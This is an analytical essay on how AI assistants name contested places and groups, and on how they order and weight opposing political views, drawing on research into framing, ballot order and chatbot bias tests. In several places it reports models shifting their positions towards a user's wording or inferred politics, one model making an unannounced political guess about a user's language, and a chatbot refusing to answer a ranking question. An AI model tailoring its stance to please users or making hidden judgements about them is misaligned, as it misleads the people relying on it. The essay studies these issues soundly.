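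Contested names for groups of people have substitutes, but they are longer. "Illegal immigrants" describes people by an offence, and "undocumented immigrants" leaves the offence out. Neither is very accurate, since many of these people hold documents, such as an expired visa. "People living in the country without legal permission" is better, but it becomes clumsy when repeated. Milder words can become loaded too. The Home Office's *Words matter* (2024), a post about the British interior ministry's style guide, treats even "migrants" as a potentially emotive label. A ministry writing to an applicant can say "you" instead, but an assistant explaining migration statistics needs a name for the group.

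Policies often have a legal name that an assistant can use. Americans who oppose the estate tax call it the "death tax", but an assistant can use the statutory term without losing accuracy. Abortion is harder, because both movements chose flattering names for themselves. *AP stylebook tweaks language in a political direction* (2017), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, suggests "pro-abortion rights" and "anti-abortion rights" as a matching pair. Many opponents of abortion would reject the second label, because it concedes that abortion is a right.

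The drawbacks are greatest for words that contain a verdict. "Terrorist" condemns people, but it also conveys something about their motives and targets. The same blog post criticizes the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, for preferring words such as "attackers", which give less information. "Attackers" does give less information, but an assistant can use a whole sentence. "Gunmen who killed 30 shoppers to force the release of prisoners" gives the reader more information than "terrorists" and leaves the verdict to them.

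"Genocide" has a legal definition, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. "Mass killing" leaves out the intent, which is often what is disputed. An assistant can avoid choosing between the terms by reporting who has alleged genocide, who denies it and whether any court has ruled. Once a court has found that genocide occurred, calling it "alleged" can create false balance. The International Court of Justice found in 2007 that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, so an assistant should call it that.

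### Six rules and two names

When no substitute works, an assistant needs a rule for choosing between the names. The table applies six rules to the gulf and the city.

| Rule | The gulf | The city |
|---|---|---|
| Official usage | Gulf of America in the US, Gulf of Mexico in Mexico | Londonderry |
| Commonest usage | Gulf of Mexico | Depends on whom one counts |
| The group's own name | No one group has the best claim | Derry for nationalists, Londonderry for unionists |
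| The user's word | Whichever the user wrote | Whichever the user wrote |
| Both names | Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America), or the reverse | Derry/Londonderry, or the reverse |
| Plain description | The sea south of Louisiana | The Walled City |

An assistant that defaults to official names still has to choose which government's usage to follow. In February 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said "it is a fact" that the water off Louisiana is called the Gulf of America, as Poynter (2025) reported. That is true of American government usage, and the Chicago Manual of Style's *Proper Names* accepts that the name officially changed, "at least in the United States".

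Trump (2025), in *Proclamation 10894—Gulf of America Day, 2025*, describes the renamed area as the US continental shelf, extending to the seaward boundary with Mexico and Cuba, so by that description the Gulf of America is only part of the sea. National Geographic follows this reading on its maps, labeling the American area and, where space allows, adding a note to explain the label. An assistant that used "Gulf of America" for the waters off Veracruz, Mexico, would be applying the name more widely than the proclamation does.

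Official usage in Northern Ireland also includes two names. The local council changed its district's name from Londonderry to Derry in 1984, and later asked the High Court to declare that the city's name had changed too. In *Application by Derry City Council for Judicial Review*, the judge, Weatherup (2007), quoted a 1613 charter under which the place was to be "named and called the city of Londonderry". He ruled that the 1984 order had renamed only the district, which was a separate entity from the city. The city therefore remained Londonderry while its council was Derry City Council, and *The Times* told its journalists to use those names. The *Independent*'s letters editor took a similar view, telling the New Statesman (2010) that the local authority "has the right to call itself whatever it wants".

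The most common name is easy to establish for the gulf but not for the city. In a 2009 poll of residents of the council district, 94% of nationalists preferred "Derry" and 79% of unionists preferred "Londonderry". Overall, 53% found changing the city's official name to Derry acceptable and 14% found it unacceptable. But when the council invited public comments that year, about three-quarters of the 12,136 replies opposed the change, many of them from outside the district. Unlike the poll, the consultation counted only people who felt strongly enough to write in.

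Using a group's own name for itself is a good rule for a people or a religion. It doesn't work for a city that two groups share, or for a gulf, which has no inhabitants.

An assistant that gives both names still has to put one first. Gannett, which publishes *USA Today*, told Nieman Lab that its newspapers would use both names for the gulf (*Trump wants news outlets to get on board with "Gulf of America"*, 2025). Its sample sentence put "Gulf of Mexico" first, while an article in one of its Mississippi papers put "Gulf of America" first. Two names may also be too few. Northern Ireland's Community Relations Council once suggested that one city call itself Derry, "known equally as Londonderry and Doire" (Doire is the Irish name).

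Some people try to avoid the choice by using a description instead of a name. Tourism Ireland, a state body, drew complaints when a social media competition gave the poet Seamus Heaney's birthplace as Londonderry. According to Business Post's *Tourism Ireland under siege over naming of Derry*, the agency's staff then concluded that they should avoid "Derry-Londonderry" in promotional material and favour "the Walled City". That works in a brochure, but less well where people need the city's name, such as on a train ticket. Another nickname, "the Maiden City", is not neutral, because it celebrates the city's resistance to a siege in 1689, which unionists commemorate.

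### How institutions combine the rules

Organisations that name places every day tend to combine the rules. AP uses "Mount McKinley" for the Alaskan peak it used to call Denali, because the mountain lies wholly inside the United States and the president has authority over federal place names. It keeps "Gulf of Mexico" because the gulf is shared. When Trump renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in 2026, AP kept the old name because, it said, a global agency needs names that broad audiences recognise (The Canadian Press, *The Associated Press says it will still refer to Lake Ontario*, 2026). Its journalists mention the new name where it is relevant to a story. National Geographic also uses the national government's name for domestic features and international usage for shared ones, but it keeps the peak's older name in brackets, as "Mt. McKinley (Denali)".

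The city is wholly inside the United Kingdom, so the same reasoning leads to "Londonderry". Few nationalists would accept that name as neutral, because they dispute British authority over the city. For the Falklands, the reasoning gives no answer until somebody decides whether the British or the Argentine name counts as the domestic one.

Nieman Lab asked 15 large news organisations what they would call the gulf. None of those that replied planned to switch entirely to the new name, but their reasons differed. *The New York Times* cited "settled, common usage", while the *Los Angeles Times* said that the president had no authority to rename places outside US territory. Both reasons now support "Gulf of Mexico", but only the first would support switching if most people came to say "Gulf of America".

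A model's default name for the gulf probably follows common usage too, because most of its training text predates 2025 and uses "Gulf of Mexico". Newer documents use both names. Bloomberg Government's *America or Mexico?* (2025) found that ConocoPhillips still used the old name in reports to investors, while Chevron had adopted "Gulf of America". An assistant summarising both companies' reports should use one name throughout, for clarity, but leave quotations unchanged.

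Google Maps uses different names in different countries. Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* explains that people in the United States see "Gulf of America", people in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else sees both. On a phone, the app determines the country from the SIM card, the network, and the language and region settings. On the web, it uses the region chosen in the user's search settings or, if none is set, the device's location. Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026) applies the same policy to Lake Ontario. Google says it is following official sources, and DW quotes the company calling the practice "longstanding".

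Most users of Google Maps therefore see a name their own government accepts. But users in the United States and Mexico, the people closest to the dispute, see a single name with no sign that another exists. Mexico's foreign ministry had asked Google not to label Mexican territorial waters as the Gulf of America, and in 2025 the government sued, as Fortune reported. Mexicans could already see the name they preferred, so the objection was to what Google showed other people.

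The policy would not help in Northern Ireland, where nationalists and unionists live in the same country and use the same phone networks. An assistant that used other clues to guess which of the contested names a user prefers would in effect be guessing their community, and often their religion.

United Nations maps carry a standard note that the names and boundaries shown do not imply official endorsement. An assistant could add a similar note to a reply, but repeating it at every mention of a city would soon become tiresome. BBC journalists write "Londonderry" when they first mention the Northern Irish city and may use "Derry" after that. This gives readers both names without doubling every reference, but it still favours the name used first.

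### Copying the user's word

Civil servants in Northern Ireland commonly reply using whichever name the letter writer used, Derry or Londonderry. The Police Ombudsman gives both names first and then uses the correspondent's. Both practices are good models for an assistant, because switching names can come across as a correction, as "Islas Falkland" would in a Spanish reply, and may confuse people. In 2007, for example, a bus company employee in Belfast told a Canadian tourist that Derry "didn't exist".

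Copying the user's term has limits. The assistant has no term to copy when a user asks what the sea south of Louisiana is called. Copying is also a poor guide when the assistant is drafting something for other people to read, such as a notice for a school with pupils from two communities that use different names. When a word carries a judgement, copying it can amount to agreement. If a user asks why "the terrorists" attacked a base, an assistant that repeats the word has accepted the user's judgement of the attack.

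A user's wording may also influence the position a model takes on an issue, as well as the terms it uses. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote matched pairs of questions on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each pair asked the same question in opposing terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They put each version to ten models five times, both as multiple choice and as an open question, and scored the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

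Every model's answers leaned towards the side whose terms the question used, and the average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. Changing the terms reversed which side the answers favoured in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna's position reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%, so some developers have evidently found a way to limit the effect.

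Multiple choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. When the open models wrote freely, as assistants normally do, they reversed in 9.8% of pairs, compared with 24.0% on multiple choice. The lower figure is uncertain, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the text. Some of the movement may also be legitimate, since the paired terms don't always mean quite the same thing.

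Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored the position each reply took, not its vocabulary, so their results don't show how often models repeat a user's term. A model could write "undocumented" throughout without changing its position, which is how an assistant that copies the user's word should behave. A person who writes "Derry" has told the assistant which name to use, but has not asked it to argue for a united Ireland.

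A single charged word can also lead a model to make a political guess. *We're Cooked!* asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an opponent, with one politically charged word as the only clue to which language was meant. The models most often chose Russian, and their other choices often matched an active or historical conflict. They did not tell the user that they had made a political judgement. Asking which language the user wanted would have been better.

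### Whether wording changes people's opinions

The choice of word matters more if it influences readers, and the evidence from studies of people is mixed. In *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013) ran survey experiments that varied the term for immigrants without legal status. The term made little difference to people's support for immigration policies, and how the question described the policy mattered more.

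Repeated exposure may have a larger effect. AP stopped using "illegal immigrant" in 2013. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) compared places whose local media relied on AP's articles to different degrees. People more exposed to the change became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies, while their views on other issues stayed the same. This was not a randomised experiment, but it is closer to how people encounter an assistant's wording, since an assistant may use the same term with the same person for years.

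Some substitutions have very large effects. Smith (1987) reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that Americans were far more willing to spend money on "the poor" than on "welfare". But the two terms are not synonyms, because "welfare" also brings to mind bureaucracy and waste. Such differences in connotation may also explain some of why the effect of terminology on models varies by topic. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that terminology had the largest effects on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and the smallest on immigration (0.28). So "illegal" and "undocumented", the standard example of loaded wording, may belong to one of the topics where word choice matters least, for models as well as people.

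### "Where possible"

By default, Askell and Carlsmith instruct Claude to prefer "neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible" on political and social topics. Operators can change this default.

The usual objection to supposedly neutral words is that they often belong to one side, but a name can also become loaded because one party objects to it. "Gulf of Mexico" had been in use for some 400 years, and until 2025 using it revealed nothing about the speaker. Within weeks of the renaming, the White House was barring AP's reporters from events for using the old name. Joshua Benton, writing for Nieman Lab, had already thought the old name was the better choice, but argued that once the ban began, giving it up would look like surrender.

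In 1984 the Northern Irish unionist politician Peter Robinson told the House of Commons that people had happily used both "Derry" and "Londonderry" until the 1960s, when republicans made a point of dropping "London" and unionists responded by stressing it. One of the best-known Protestant societies is still called the Apprentice Boys of Derry.

These histories make the instruction hard to apply. If an objection is enough to make a word loaded, any government can stop an assistant from using a name by complaining about it. If objections don't count, the assistant will always use the established name, which favours whoever had the power to establish it. Londonderry, for example, has "London" in its name in recognition of the London merchants who paid for the new walled city in the 1610s.

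A workable approximation is to ask whether people on both sides would accept a term as accurate, even if they would not choose it. "People living in the country without legal permission" probably passes, since it states the breach of immigration law without turning it into a label. Neither name for the city passes, and "where possible" gives no guidance on what to do then. The best available practice is probably the Police Ombudsman's, which is to use the user's word and mention the other name once if readers may not know it or if the dispute is relevant. If the user has not supplied a name, the assistant still has to put one first.

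Another criticism is that careful labels distract from larger assumptions. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* criticizes AP's editors for worrying about the politest word for an immigrant but not about whether anyone should police borders. The experiments on models give this some support. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also wrote questions with opposing premises, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Changing the premise moved the models' answers by 1.14 points on average, compared with 0.74 for changing the terminology, although the premise questions differed in more than a few words. An assistant could use the most careful term for immigrants and still accept, without comment, a user's assumption that there are too many of them.

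## The order and space given to each viewpoint

An assistant can choose careful words for both sides of a dispute and still favour one by how it arranges the reply. If a user asks whether the death penalty is justified, the assistant has to decide which views to include, which to put first and how much space to give each. A reply can include both sides but spend four of its five paragraphs on the case for abolition. It can also give the two sides equal length but leave out people who would keep the penalty only for terrorism.

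### Which views to include

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates omission from slanted wording. Its AI judges flag a reply for "selection bias" when it leaves out one side's facts or arguments, and for "framing bias" when it uses loaded contrasts or hedges one side more than the other.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six models for omission. It asked them political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

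| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer was only right-leaning |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | No breakdown given |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | Some were only right-leaning |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% gave both sides |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | More right-leaning answers than any other model |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% gave both sides |

Marketing was a poor predictor of what the models left out. Gab advertises Arya as a conservative model, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an opponent of "woke" AI.

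Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages are all consistent with a list of 30 questions, and in that case Claude and Grok differed by one answer. The three categories also don't measure the order or space given to each side. An answer that argued for abolition at length and ended with one sentence for the other side would presumably count as giving both sides.

A bigger problem is that the test treats including both sides as ideal for every question. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini argued in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Including that argument counts towards a balanced score. But the United Nations Charter forbids wars of conquest, and a reader who got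 the economic argument without that fact would be worse informed than one who got neither.

Other tests might also have ranked the models differently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and asked nine leading ones to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but clustered around the centre on the referendums, and a model's questionnaire answers did not predict its referendum votes. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models partly adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. If so, a journalist and a voter may get different answers to the same questions. The *Post*'s result is good evidence that several models often left out one side when answering its questions, but weaker evidence of how far each model leans in general.

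### Which view comes first

An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the position of an option or argument. Some of the best evidence comes from California's ballots, because the state orders candidates by lottery. Until 1975 it listed incumbents first in most statewide races. Its supreme court struck down that practice, along with alphabetical order, and the legislature replaced them with a randomly ordered alphabet. Officials draw the letters from a container and use the result to order the candidates in the first of 80 districts. In each later district, the previous district's top name moves to the bottom.

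*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used the lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. It compared each candidate's vote share in districts where the candidate appeared first on the ballot with the share elsewhere. The table shows some of the average gains in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

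| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |
| Libertarian | 0.23 (0.02) | 6.59 (1.42) |
| Republican | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Democratic | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |

Being listed first on the ballot had no measurable effect for the major parties in general elections, but it helped their candidates in primaries, where everyone on the ballot has the same party label. Ho and Imai attribute this to the effort of reading about each candidate. Voters who know little may stop at the first acceptable name, but different party labels give them a reason to look further down. A different order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of primary races.

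An earlier analysis found that George W. Bush gained about 9.5 points in California in 2000 from being listed first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai show that the districts where he was listed first also had more registered Republicans. The state holds only one lottery per election and then rotates the names, so a single contest can produce coincidences like this. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, Bush's gain fell to about one point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

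Being listed first on the ballot also helps some candidates more than others. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied 29,076 nonpartisan local elections in California. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning a seat by almost nine percentage points, and a white man's by just under 2.5.

The pattern in these figures probably applies to AI assistants, but the figures themselves do not carry over directly, because voters choose between names whereas an assistant's users read arguments. A user with a firm view on the death penalty resembles a voter who knows which party they support, while a user asking about an unfamiliar local tax is more like a primary voter and may be more influenced by the order of the arguments.

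Experiments with search results have found much larger effects. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Biased rankings shifted the voters' preferences by 20% or more, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*. In a follow-up, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Everyone had access to the same pages, but one group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, another saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate.

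Across the two biased groups, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. In separate experiments, a banner warning of the bias cut the rise to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results removed the effect.

The percentages in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) measure growth in the number of people who held the view the rankings favoured, not the share of people who changed sides. In an experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous, 246 people saw biased rankings. The number who held the favoured view rose by 25%, from 124 before searching to 155 afterwards, but their share of the group rose by only about 13 percentage points. The number of supporters rose by 30.9% for fracking and by 17.8% for whether people are born gay. All the participants had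 said beforehand that they had no strong beliefs on the topic.

Search rankings also affect which arguments people see. The 30 results filled five pages, so someone who stopped after the first page saw mostly one side. Users are much more likely to read both sides when an assistant's short reply puts them in adjacent paragraphs, so order should have a smaller effect there.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Putting an AI summary at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes further towards the summary's position. The additional shift was 0.10 standard deviations when the summary stressed benefits and 0.17 when it stressed harms, though only the second figure was statistically significant by itself. Seeing a summary at all moved attitudes by about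 0.26 standard deviations. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, from an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced their judgement more.

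Neither experiment changed which argument came first within a single chatbot reply, so they give only a rough idea of how large the effect of order might be there. The argument placed second may even have the advantage in some replies. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* explains that people sometimes give more weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence, depending partly on whether they form a judgement as they go or only at the end.

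### Fixed, random, or ordered by a reason

The simplest rule is a fixed order, such as always putting the case for a proposal before the case against. Users can learn what to expect, and a developer can check that the assistant follows the rule. But any advantage from the order goes to the same side every time, and it may build up. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, one search with biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 14.3%, and the rise reached 22.6% after three searches.

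Tossing a coin to decide which side comes first removes, on average, the advantage of going first. Suppose 1,000 people with no opinion ask about the death penalty, and whichever side comes first persuades 53 of every 100 readers. If the same side always came first, it would persuade about 530 people, but with a coin toss each side would persuade the same number on average.

| Rule | Readers who favour abolition | Readers who favour keeping the penalty |
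|---|---|---|
| Abolition always first | 530 | 470 |
| Coin toss: 500 readers see abolition first | 265 | 235 |
| Coin toss: 500 readers see abolition second | 235 | 265 |
| Coin toss: total | 500 | 500 |

The coin toss eliminates abolition's lead of 60 readers, but each reply still tilts its readers 53 to 47 towards one side. If the readers would have split evenly without an order effect, paragraph order decided the opinion of 30 people under both rules. With the fixed order, all 30 moved towards abolition, and with the coin toss, 15 moved each way.

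More generally, let *p* be the share of replies that put abolition first and *t* the gap between the first and second positions, which is six percentage points here. Abolition's average lead is then

(2*p* − 1) × *t*.

When *p* = ½, the lead is zero no matter how large *t* is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, points out that even an agent that always picks the first product on the list will choose each of two products half the time if researchers balance the order. An even average therefore doesn't prove that order had no effect.

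Randomising the order cancels the advantage of going first only if both sides gain equally from it, and the candidates in the elections Freeder studied did not. Suppose first place adds five points to an unfamiliar view but only one point to a familiar one. Out of 100 readers who would otherwise split evenly, 55 choose the unfamiliar view when it comes first and 49 when it comes second. If a coin toss decides the order, the unfamiliar view gets 52 readers on average, two more than it would with no order effect. Randomising also may not remove every effect of layout. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* found that the design of a ballot can still influence how people rank candidates when the order is fully random.

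Random ordering cancels out across users but does little for any one of them. Someone who asks about the same dispute in four separate conversations has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the same side first every time. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could alternate instead, much as California rotates names through its districts. It could also alternate within a reply, starting with the abolitionists on wrongful convictions and with their opponents on justice for victims. Similar alternation removed the effect in the search experiment, although one side still has to go first. By the researchers' measure, even the alternating list leaned slightly towards Cameron (−0.39, compared with −2.86 for the list that put his pages first).

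Random order suits a list better than an argument, because an objection makes little sense before the claim it answers. Two classmates who compare replies to the same question may also wonder why theirs differ.

An assistant that orders viewpoints by the strength of their evidence can give a reason for the order. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the reply should start by saying that they do not. Any extra weight readers give to what comes first then favors the right answer, and a reader who stops after one sentence still gets it. The rule works for the factual parts of the death penalty debate, such as whether executions deter murder, but not for whether the state should ever execute anyone.

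Ordering by public support gives an answer in both cases. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to the Gallup polling that The Decoder cites, so an American user would see the case for it first. But the assistant has to assume a country to apply the rule, and its reply would change with the polls even if the arguments didn't. The rule also gives the most popular view a further advantage. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which showing what percentage of commenters agreed made people conform more to the majority.

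A developer can use different rules for different kinds of questions. The best combination is probably to order factual claims by evidence and to alternate between the sides on questions of value. Public support is worth reporting when a user asks what people think, but it is a weak reason for putting an argument first.

### How much space each view gets

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not among the public. They first have to decide which sources are reliable on the subject, then judge how prominent each view is in them. A general article may leave out a view that only a tiny minority holds, so the article about the Earth does not have to address the view that it is flat.

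Giving each view space in exact proportion to its expert support does not work in a short reply. If 3% of experts reject a finding, their share of a 300-word answer is nine words, barely enough to state their position. An assistant can still follow the purpose of the rule by explaining the minority view briefly and making clear how few experts hold it.

The rule guards against false balance, which means giving equal space to views with very unequal evidence. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many members of a panel of economists took each side on a series of questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They saw less difference between the questions on which the economists nearly all agreed and those on which the panel was divided, even though everyone had the same numbers. An assistant that gives two views a paragraph each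 may therefore mislead its users even if it also reports that 97% of experts hold the first.

AI summaries can also make a dispute look more balanced than it is. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Govers and colleagues in which people who read AI summaries of polarised social media threads wrongly thought the threads were balanced.

Giving views space in proportion to their evidence works when evidence can make one answer more likely than another. Every good study of vaccines and autism makes one answer more likely, so the competing views can be compared by their evidence, and a reader who wants the truth has reason to want more space for the stronger one. Parts of the death penalty debate are similar, because researchers can study whether executions deter murder, how often courts convict innocent people and how the cost compares with life imprisonment.

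As with the Falklands, agreeing on the facts would not end the dispute. Someone who believes murderers deserve to die could accept every finding and keep that belief, and so could someone who believes the state must never kill a prisoner. Evidence therefore cannot determine how much of the reply each principle should get.

Expert agreement can help an assistant decide how much space to give each view on vaccines, because it indicates what the evidence shows. Counting experts does not solve the problem when the question is whether murderers deserve death. A survey of philosophers shows how many hold each view, but nobody can check their past answers against results. Philosophers who believe in moral truths might object, rightly, that some moral arguments are still better than others. Nobody would want a reply to give equal space to a defence of slavery, for example, but people agree about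 slavery so widely that an assistant can treat the question as settled. The death penalty is harder because informed people remain divided.

Equal space is a reasonable default for disputes with no neutral option because it is fair to the people who disagree, not because of the strength of their evidence. The assistant must still decide how many sides there are, such as whether the Falkland Islanders count as a separate side from Britain and Argentina. Equal word counts can also mislead. In a death penalty debate, "the state must not kill" takes one sentence, while an argument from crime statistics may need a paragraph. A better standard is to give each side enough room to make its strongest argument and answer the other side's.

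A test that only checks whether both sides appear, as the *Post*'s did, could easily miss uneven emphasis. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts just before the November midterms, with its memory feature on and off. Only two of 576 answers about how to vote made an outright recommendation. But with memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and their preliminary analysis suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

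### When the user asks for a ranking

Users sometimes explicitly ask for a ranking. In June 2025 an American free-speech non-profit asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the answers. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had ranked Donald Trump last and that one had refused to answer. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, instead lists ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the three that ranked Trump last.

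Bailey argued that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law by advertising their chatbots as neutral. He asked for internal documents explaining the ranking and suggested the companies could lose the legal immunity that protects neutral publishers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treated the letters as political pressure on the companies.

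The chatbots and Bailey used different criteria, so the ranking was not the "straightforward historical question" that the press release calls it. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots had cited rhetoric and associates, including the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Bailey pointed to Trump's support for Israel, such as moving the American embassy to Jerusalem and signing the Abraham Accords. Both sides could accept all of these facts and still disagree about the ranking.

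A small example shows how much the criterion matters. Imagine that president A scores 8 out of 10 for policy and 2 for personal conduct, while president B scores 5 and 6. If policy has weight *w* and conduct has the rest, A ranks higher when

8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Two people who agree on all four scores will rank the presidents in opposite orders if one gives policy a weight of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.7.

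Rankings also exaggerate small differences. In a ranking of five presidents, one has to come last even if the bottom two are nearly tied. Similarly, GPT-4o appeared to rank nationalities until Khan and colleagues let it answer "no preference".

Because the user asked for a ranking, the assistant's default is the criterion it applies. A good reply would state that the order depends on whether one judges policy, rhetoric or something else, and give the main evidence on each president. It could then offer to rank them by whichever criterion the user chooses. If the user wants a single list without choosing, the assistant can provide one and name the criterion it used. Refusing would probably have kept the companies from receiving a letter, but it would have withheld undisputed facts. Moving Trump up the list because an attorney general complained would be worse. The letters gave the companies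 a reason to explain the criterion, but no reason to think Bailey's criterion was right.

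## Setting one default for all users

A developer can settle these choices with one published rule that applies to every user who has not asked for something else. The same rule can still lead to different answers. For example, if the rule is to use the law of the place where the user works, people working in California and Florida get different answers about the same contract. Political questions are harder because they often turn on values. Nobody can look up whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, so under a single rule, supporters and opponents would get much the same reply.

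### The case for one published rule

When all users get the same default, people who know the rule can roughly predict an assistant's replies. If a teacher sets an exercise that uses the assistant, two pupils who compare their replies will find the same views in both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the public needs a clear framework for how AI systems behave.

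A single rule also treats users equally. Without one, an answer about disputed territory can change with the language the question is asked in. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Readers on each side could think a machine had confirmed their claim, without knowing that the other side got a different answer.

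The best argument for a single default is probably that the public can check it. If a company says that its assistant presents both sides, a journalist can test that claim by asking it a few hundred questions. If the assistant adapts to each person, the test shows only how it answers that journalist. Even small political leans are worth catching. In an experiment from early 2024 that Stray describes, conversations with language models raised people's intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's eventual margin in the popular vote. The models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts", so ordinary replies may move people less.

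The same figure can also be an argument against a single default. If that default leans one way, it pushes every user in that direction, while the effects of many assistants with different leanings may partly cancel out. Scrutiny helps only if someone checks the default and the developer fixes the problems they find.

Developers can reduce the influence of a model's own positions on its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on topics that included 50 public-policy questions. When the researchers asked the models to argue for one side, every model did so faithfully for either side, whatever its own starting position. When they presented the same topics as requests for advice on a real decision, the models took less account of the user's stated preference and were no less opinionated. Since the models were able to put their own positions aside, how far they do so in advice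 depends on how developers train them.

### Eight approximations and their costs

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no default a developer chooses can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. A moderate view is still a political view, and taking no position helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can confirm that a rule will have neutral effects, because its consequences are uncertain, or that it was written with neutral aims, because nobody can read the writer's mind. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with opinions write and select the training text, and a model that is neutral on average can still lean in a particular reply, since it chooses its words partly at random.

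These reasons are not equally strong. Biased training text makes neutrality hard to reach but not impossible, and a rule may have a neutral aim even if nobody can prove it. The point about tolerance and moderation is harder to answer. Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, but only for people who already value tolerance. It requires that nobody justify a rule by claiming that one way of life is superior.

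They propose eight approximations at three levels.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users lose information they may need, such as what their rights are |
| One reply | Avoidance | The assistant gives related facts but no direct answer | Users get confused or frustrated, and the chosen fact can imply a view |
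| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | The assistant sets out every reasonable view | Replies get long, weak views look stronger, and people dispute what is reasonable |
| One reply | Output transparency | The assistant takes a side and labels its lean | A labelled lean can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats all users and comparable topics alike | Nobody gets a reply that fits their own case |
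| One system | Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's lean | Users hear their own views back |
| One system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leans and their sources | The leans remain |
| Whole market | Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leans compete | Answers conflict, and poorer groups may not get an assistant of their own |

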